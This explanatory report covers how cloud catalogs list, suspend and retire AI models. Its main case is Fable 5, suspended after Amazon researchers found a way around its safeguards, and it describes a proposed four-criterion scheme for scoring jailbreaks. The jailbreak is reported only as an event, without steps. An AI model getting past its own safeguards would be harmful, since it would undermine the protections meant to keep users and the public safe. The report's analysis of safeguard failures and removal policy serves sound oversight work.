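Fable 5 was in the catalogs for four days. AWS put it on Bedrock on 9 June, the day Anthropic released it. That week, Amazon's researchers found a way around its safeguards and told Anthropic. Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy mentioned the problem to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

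The next day, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which barred foreign nationals from using them anywhere in the world. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. AWS presumably had to switch them off on Bedrock, because Anthropic's staff have no access to the machines that run Claude there.

Amazon tested the model and reported its concerns to the government. Nothing public suggests that it planned to remove the model from Bedrock. Other companies may have raised concerns too. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five others called senior officials. Amazon's spokesperson said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it keeps those conversations private.

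Anthropic thought the order was disproportionate. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that a narrow jailbreak shouldn't be enough to recall a model, because every developer's safeguards have such weaknesses. Anthropic later tried to reproduce the finding with other models. Several less capable ones found the same software flaws, and all eight it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one demonstration of an attack.

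Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who received Amazon's report from Anthropic, also told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders normally ask. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for dismissing the problem when the company could have fixed it or paused access.

If Anthropic's tests are right, the removal didn't follow a consistent rule about capability, because Opus 4.8 could do the same things and stayed on sale. Microsoft declared Claude generally available on Foundry on 29 June, while Fable 5 was still suspended. Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026) called the contrast "hard to miss".

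The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services the next day, and the model returned to the cloud catalogs soon after, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

The episode also produced a draft that could become a rule for removals. In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company said it was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a way to score jailbreaks by four criteria:

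- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily someone could find or learn it

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the proposal's first criterion. The proposal doesn't yet set a score at which a company should withdraw a model, so two companies could agree on how serious a jailbreak was and still disagree about whether to withdraw the model.

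### Routine retirements

Most models leave a catalog because a newer one has replaced them. Microsoft retired Grok 3, Grok 3 Mini and the reasoning and non-reasoning versions of Grok 4 Fast on 1 May 2026, according to its retirement schedule. Software that still calls a retired model gets an error.

Microsoft gives no reasons in the schedule, but safety is an unlikely one here. It named Grok 4.1 Fast Non-Reasoning as the replacement, even though it reports "significantly higher jailbreak success rates" for that model on the model card. xAI also retired the older models from its own service two weeks later to concentrate on its newest generation, as it announced in *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026*.

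R1's removal looks just as ordinary. Microsoft classed it as "legacy", a label for models with newer and more capable successors, and set its retirement for 13 August 2026. Microsoft recommended two DeepSeek V4 models as replacements for some of the developer's other ageing models, so it wasn't turning away from DeepSeek.

A sudden removal is easy to tell from a planned one, since Fable 5 disappeared within hours, whereas Microsoft publishes retirement dates in advance. A safety removal would be much harder to spot if Microsoft had doubts about a model already due to retire and set an earlier date, because the schedule entry would look like any other.

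### Why there may be no record of a refusal

Neither company appears to have said publicly that it refused a third-party model over its safety results, and no developer is known to have complained of being turned away. In one of the nearest cases, Microsoft kept DeepSeek's app out of its store but hosted the model. In the other, Hugging Face leaves out models that need unreviewed code if it can't fix them, but that rule is about files rather than safety results, and Hugging Face doesn't name the models.

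Refusals could easily happen without becoming public. The cloud company would gain little by announcing one and might damage a business relationship, and the developer would probably not want people to know that its model had failed. A developer could also withdraw its request early, or never make one after an informal warning. Customers can ask Microsoft to add a model, but Microsoft doesn't appear to publish the requests it turns down.

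The lack of a publicly known refusal proves little. If each refusal had a one-in-ten chance of becoming public, there would be a 35% chance that none of ten refusals had come out (0.9¹⁰), and about a 4% chance that none of 30 had. At that rate, the lack of a known case is decent evidence against dozens of refusals, but weak evidence against a few. If the chance were only one in fifty, there would be a 36% chance that even 50 refusals had all stayed secret.

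A refusal is more likely to become public when the model is famous. Reporters learned of Microsoft's "very ugly" test results for Grok 4 while the company was still deciding how to list it, so a final refusal would probably have leaked too. A small developer's model could fail the same tests without attracting attention.

A model's absence from a catalog is even weaker evidence, because models are missing for many reasons. In early 2025, Microsoft described its main OpenAI models as "exclusively available on Azure", so they were absent from Bedrock at the time for business reasons. A licence that forbids commercial use would keep a model out however safe it was. Bedrock had no Grok models in 2025, but this did not show that Amazon had rejected them after the Hitler posts, and a year later Amazon was in talks to add them.

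Amazon has also made it easier for customers to refuse models themselves. Bedrock used to require customers to enable each serverless model before using it. It now enables these models automatically, although customers still have to fill in a form before first using Anthropic's. Organisations that want fewer models have to block the ones they don't want, and AWS's *Simplified model access in Amazon Bedrock* provides sample code for this. One sample, labelled "DenyDeepseekEverywhere", blocks every DeepSeek model across an organisation.
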